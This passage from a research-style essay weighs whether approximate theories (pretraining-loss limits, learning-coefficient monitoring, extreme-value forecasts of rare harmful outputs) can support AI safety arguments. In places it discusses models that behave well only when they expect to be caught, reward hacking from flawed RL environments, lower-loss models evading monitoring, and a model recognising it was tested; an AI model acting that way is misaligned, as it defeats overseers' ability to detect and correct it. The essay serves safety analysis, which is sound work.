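Conversely, in early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall about seven times faster, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's estimate, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on December 5.

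They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer or correct mistakes. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indices, so their scores reflect this skill as well as the quality of the base model. OpenAI's progress may have depended more on this skill in some periods and more on the base model in others.

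For example, suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, with 1 point coming from lower loss and 13 from better use of output tokens. If loss starts to fall seven times as fast, its contribution might rise to 7 points. The total would then stay at 14 only if the contribution from better use of output tokens fell from 13 to 7 at about the same time. That is possible, but the hypothesis can explain why the indices show no break only if the two changes nearly cancel.

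METR published the explanation as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. Researchers could test the explanation by giving old and new models the same strict limit on output tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should show a clearer acceleration in 2026 than the ordinary indices do.

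## What must a safety argument show before it relies on such an approximation?

Researchers usually find out that an asymptotic formula has failed when an experiment disagrees with it. A safety argument often concerns events that nobody wants to observe even once, so anyone relying on the formula must know the size and direction of its error beforehand. Several kinds of safety argument now depend on such approximations. There isn't yet enough evidence for any of these arguments to show that a model is safe, but some are good enough for less demanding purposes.

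### A 10% error in a logarithm

Theories often approximate the logarithm of a probability, and a small error in the logarithm can be a large error in the probability. Suppose a leading-order estimate gives a harmful output a log-probability of −20 per query, but the true value is −18. The estimate is off by only about 10%, but the predicted probability is about 2 in a billion and the true one is about 15 in a billion. A developer who serves a billion queries should therefore expect about seven times as many harmful outputs as the estimate predicts.

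| Estimated log-probability | Estimated probability | Probability if the true logarithm is 10% closer to zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 17% | 1.2 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.6 |
| −20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 |
| −100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 22,000 |

The same formula can therefore be accurate enough for common behaviors but useless for the rare ones that worry safety researchers most. Estimating a probability near e^(−20) to within a factor of two requires getting its logarithm right to within about 3.5%.

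### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's November 2026 post, which published OpenAI's loss record, also proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists three advantages of using loss. It sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before the riskier RL stage begins.

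The proposal treats loss as the leading term in a model's capability and everything after pretraining as a correction. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss as GPT-4o. In this comparison, the neglected correction is more than twice as large as the leading term. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3, which is the first of three drawbacks Kaplan raised in reply.

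Newer models are closer together, but ranking them by loss can still give the wrong order. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, and a higher score, 177.4.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it needs to be. They could do this without weakening the finished model by changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or using test text in a different format from the training text. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure does a company almost no harm. To get a lower score on a capability index, the company would have to make its product worse or lie.

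*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on such text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this. They might find it much harder to judge a company that had switched to predicting several tokens at once or adopted an odd tokenizer, because it could have legitimate reasons for doing so.

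The third drawback is that if only pretraining is limited, companies can instead put much more RL on a smaller base model, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

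Kaplan also reports that in automated audits of four models that entered post-training together, the score for misaligned behavior (lower is better) fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. It is weak evidence because there are only four models, and the best-behaved one was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI found, however, that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors improve too.

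A fixed limit also gives an unpredictable amount of time. On the trend before February 2026, OpenAI's loss would have taken three years to fall by 0.066. At the faster rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to the following months, it would take five months. Nobody knows how close the loss is to the irreducible loss, a problem that Pachocki acknowledged. Anthropic's strongest internal model has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If the irreducible loss on that text is 0.15, the improvement over Fable 5.2 removed 14% of the loss that more training could remove, but if it is 0.20, the improvement removed 32%.

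Researchers have checked that loss at least roughly tracks progress within a company's own series of models. They have not established how capable a model can become while its loss stays at the limit. A developer could measure this by freezing one base model and recording how much capability each further round of RL adds. This matters a lot because Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

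Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, including its overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and the companies would wait before using a new model for capabilities research so that the evaluators had time. The correction would then be measured directly instead of assumed to be small.

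### Singular learning theory as a monitor

Loss curves for large models are mostly smooth, which could hide important changes in how a model computes its answers. In singular learning theory, the local learning coefficient should change when the posterior jumps to a more accurate solution. If training works similarly, a safety team could watch the coefficient for signs that a model has developed a new internal mechanism, and examine the model before deploying it. Murfet and the research group Timaeus have pursued this idea.

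In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Murfet describes two gaps in the argument. First, the theory gives the leading terms of the posterior for large samples, and unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted jumps even in toy systems. Second, Murfet says no rigorous argument justifies the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Researchers therefore have to make a prediction and test it.

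Murfet's team studied transformers with about three million parameters, trained on ordinary text. Training went through four or five stages that differed in what the network had learned to do, and most of them were barely visible in the loss. This supports the practical claim, since these were small models but not toy models. Murfet says it remains unclear whether the prediction matters for very large models.

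A safety case would also need the rate of missed changes, which these experiments were not designed to measure. Finding a stage when the coefficient moves doesn't show that nothing changed while it stayed still. Suppose a large model's coefficient is estimated at 10,000 with a standard error of 1%, and a new, unwanted mechanism changes it by 10. That change is only a tenth of the standard error, too small to detect reliably. Researchers could measure the miss rate by training hidden behaviors of various sizes into some copies of a model, then asking a team that doesn't know which copies were altered to detect the behaviors from the coefficient alone.

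### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries and then serve billions. The worst response in deployment could be far worse than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the test to deployment using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws.

The method starts with each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behavior. For a specific output, the model's own token probabilities give p directly, even when p is much too small to show up in sampling. The next step converts p to a score,

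s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. For a broad class of distributions, the chance that a random query scores above s falls roughly exponentially once s is high enough. The highest score among n queries then grows in proportion to ln n, and a straight line fitted to the top scores gives a forecast for any larger n.

Suppose the worst of 100 test queries typically has probability e^(−40) of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has probability e^(−20). If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for the worst query is e^(−10) among 10,000, e^(−5) among 100,000, and e^(−2.5), or about 8%, among a million. The model should therefore be expected to produce the behavior fairly readily for someone, even though no query in the test came close to producing it.

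The approximation here is the exponential tail, which can take an enormous sample to reach. If the scores follow a bell curve that passes through the same two points, the worst query in a million has p = 1.2%, and the forecast is seven times too high. A developer who trusted the forecast would then err on the side of caution.

The dangerous error comes from kinds of queries that the test didn't include. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no example of it, so the fitted line would probably not reflect it. A million real queries would include about ten. The forecast for the worst query would still be 8%, when the correct figure is close to 100%.

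The paper discusses these weak points. It leaves for later work testing how well each extreme-value distribution fits, modeling whether the evaluation queries cover the tail, and estimating the uncertainty of the forecasts. It suggests that past queries may represent future ones for many kinds of risk. That seems reasonable for accidents in ordinary use but much less so for attacks, because attackers share tricks once they find them.

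Two of its suggestions would help. The developer can keep forecasting after release, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a running indicator and refining the line as real queries arrive. The developer can also search for queries that trigger the behavior. Finding one proves that the worst case is at least that bad, whatever the shape of the tail, but failing to find one proves little.

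### Which solutions does training favor?

Some arguments about AI risk depend on which of two models training produces. One does what its developers intended, and the other behaves well only when it expects that misbehavior would be caught. If both fit the training data equally well, the data can't distinguish them, so people use theory to predict which is more likely.

In Bayesian theory, a solution with a larger volume of nearly equivalent parameter settings has more of the posterior, so the log odds between two solutions are the difference between their log volumes. For networks with millions of parameters, these log volumes are large in magnitude. Suppose they are −10,000 for the intended solution and −10,050 for the other. The difference favors the intended solution by a factor of e^50. But if the approximation to each log volume is off by 1%, each is uncertain by about 100, and either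 solution could be the more probable one. A formula that is 99% accurate for both solutions therefore can't establish which is more probable unless its two errors nearly cancel, and nobody has shown that they do for a pair of this kind.

Infinite-width theory predicts the order in which a network learns different functions and how long each one takes. The fixed-kernel theory got the order right for Karkada and colleagues' feature-learning networks but exaggerated the differences in training time. If it predicts that one function takes 10,000 times as much training as another, such networks would need only about 100 times as much.

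That is a serious error for a safety argument. Even if the theory correctly predicts that a model learns an unwanted behavior second, it can greatly overestimate how long that takes. Someone might then conclude that the model will never learn the behavior because it would take thousands of times longer than the training run, when in fact the run is long enough.

The answer can also change with the length of the run. Baglioni and colleagues' samplers eventually left the plateau that matched the theory. A statement about what training favors needs to specify the optimizer and the number of steps. For language models, it also needs to cover any RL stage, because the reward changes which solutions fit.

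The most helpful evidence would come from a task that a network can solve in two ways, both known in advance. Researchers could use the theory to calculate the odds that a network learns each solution, then train several hundred networks and count how many learn each one. They would have to repeat this at several network sizes, since the formula might work only for small networks.

### Can theory beat sampling?

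The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is interested in estimating a network's behavior from its weights instead of by running it on many inputs. Wide random networks are a natural first case, and sampling is the baseline that such estimates need to outperform.

To beat sampling, a theoretical estimate of a network's mean output must be more accurate for the same amount of computation. One approach tracks the means and covariances of the neurons' signals from layer to layer. For a network of width m, pushing an m × m covariance matrix through one layer takes about 2m³ multiplications, while running the network on a single input takes m² per layer. The theoretical estimate therefore takes about as much computation as 2m runs. Averaging over 2m runs gives a sampling error of 1/√(2m) times the output's standard deviation, so at width 1,000 the theoretical estimate's error must be below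 2.2% of that standard deviation.

If the terms that the theory neglects cause an error of 10/m (1% here), the theory does better, and its advantage grows with width. If they cause an error of 1/√m, it does worse at every width. The estimate becomes exact in the infinite-width limit in both cases, so proving that it does so doesn't establish whether the theory does better.

Theory could be much more useful for rare events, since 2,000 runs provide little information about anything that happens less than about once in a thousand inputs. But leading-order estimates also tend to be least accurate for these events. For ReLU networks with ten layers of width 128 and Gaussian weights, the infinite-width Gaussian approximation predicts that about one random initialization in 16,000 gives an output more than four standard deviations from zero. Including the random variance that builds up with depth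 raises this to about one in 600. A sample of 10,000 such networks would contain about 17 of these outputs, enough to show that the first estimate was too low by a factor of about 25.

This comparison is possible because the event isn't very rare and the weights are random. A safety argument would apply the estimate to a trained network, whose weights are no longer independent, and to an event too rare to sample. If an estimate beats sampling on random networks, that is a good reason to try it on trained ones, starting with events common enough to check by sampling.

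### What the argument should state

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured safety claims that outsiders could verify or refute. Outsiders could verify or refute an argument from an asymptotic theory, because its assumptions are mathematical and most come with numbers. The argument would have to include the following.

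A safety argument must first state the expansion parameter and its value for the actual system, because the claim that corrections are small has no content until the parameter is named. Calling a network "wide" doesn't give that value. The parameter is k/m for an untrained ReLU network, d/√n or d²/n for the Laplace approximation, and t²/m for a linear recurrent network after t steps.

No series expansion shows when proxies such as loss and compute are accurate, but a measured ratio sometimes can. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU AI Act was drafted. The remaining 1–10% was small enough that pretraining compute was a decent proxy for capability. Developers have since turned to synthetic data, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and RL for reasoning, and the proxy has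 become steadily worse.

The safety argument must next estimate the first neglected term, in the units used for the decision. Suppose a developer requires the chance of some failure to be below one in a million, and the leading-order estimate is one in 100 million. The margin is a factor of 100, or 4.6 in the natural logarithm. That margin is probably comfortable if the next term could change the logarithm by 1, but if it could change the logarithm by 10, the estimate shouldn't count in the model's favor. If nobody can calculate the next term, the developer has to measure the error on smaller systems and show how it changes with size.

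The safety argument needs a test of the approximation at a held-out scale, with the forecast written down before the result is known. The test should extrapolate in the same quantity as deployment will, and by as large a factor. If a forecast of rare outputs holds on 1,000 times as many queries as were used to make it, that supports extrapolating by a factor of 1,000 in queries, but not to a new model or a different population of users. A scaling law that held at ten times the compute still needs testing before the argument relies on it at 1,000 times.

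Some uses need a bound rather than a best estimate. The bound must be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or on the capability of a model that passes a loss test. The simplest such bound comes from sampling. If N independent queries produce no harmful output, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate of e^(−20) this way takes about 1.5 billion queries with no harmful output, drawn from the same distribution as real ones. That number makes theoretical estimates tempting, and it roughly indicates how much evidence they are supposed to replace.

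Finally, the argument should list the changes in training that would void it. The history of compute thresholds shows why. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling laws made frontier AI comparatively easy to track, because regulators could roughly predict a model's capability from its inputs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But according to 机器之心's report on a post by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that, and often far fewer. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵.

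The laws relied on a link between compute and capability that depended on how models were trained, and companies found better ways to train them. A loss limit could fail similarly if a company replaced next-token prediction with a text-diffusion objective, or moved some of its ordinary pretraining into the RL stage. A safety argument based on a loss limit should state that it no longer holds after such a change, and someone outside the company should be able to find out when one happens.

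### When a rough theory is good enough

These are demanding requirements, and most useful science would fail them. Defenders of these theories can fairly answer that a theory may help people decide what to measure, or which design to try, without being numerically accurate. For example, Kosson and colleagues found that the central assumption of the feature-learning theory behind μP held only briefly at the start of language-model training. Developers still got from the theory a rule for scaling learning rates that they could test and repair. When the rule fails, they see training go badly and waste some compute.

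The same defense applies to much of what Timaeus does. The theory suggested there might be stages of training that barely showed in the loss curve. Murfet says reading anything into the curve's small bumps without the other results "would feel like tea leaf reading". Once researchers have located a stage, they can check by other means what the network learned in it, and the finding no longer depends on the large-sample formula.

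People who reject an untested theory usually fall back on intuition, which has no error bars. Even a poor predictor can be better than intuition for choosing what to try next. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranking reasoning models from different families by loss gave an average rank correlation of 0.36 with their actual performance. If scores follow a bell curve, this means picking the better of two models about 62% of the time. Measures based on worked expert solutions, which Arkil Patel describes as keeping the smoothness of loss while adding information about the task, reached a correlation of 0.81, or about 81% of the time under the same assumption. Both are better than chance for deciding which model to study first, but far too unreliable for deciding which model is safe to release.

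This defense also partly applies to loss limits. Larsen and colleagues list serious flaws in the proposal but support it anyway, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think AI development should slow down now for several independent reasons, so a limit can be worth having even if it isn't set at exactly the right loss. Mowshowitz likewise thinks it is fine if the figures can't be compared between companies at first, because the path of each company's own models matters most at that stage.

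They are right about a limit used as a reason to stop. If it triggers too early, the world loses some time. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep improving their algorithms while the limit held, so lifting it could cause a burst of progress. Lorica reports that Anthropic has a similar worry. These harms are real but survivable, and people can revise the limit as they learn more.

The defense fails when a company uses the same number to justify continuing, because a model that hasn't reached the loss limit may still be dangerous, as the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 suggests. Results from the other theories also support caution better than they support continuing. A jump in the learning coefficient is a reason to inspect a model's internals, but the absence of a jump doesn't show that the model is safe. A forecast that some user will obtain a dangerous answer is a reason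 to delay a release, but a reassuring forecast from the same fitted line is reliable only if the test included every kind of query that matters. A wrong number is also harder to ignore than a wrong hunch, because a committee that sees 2 × 10⁻⁹ may not ask for the further evidence it would request if it heard "probably fine".
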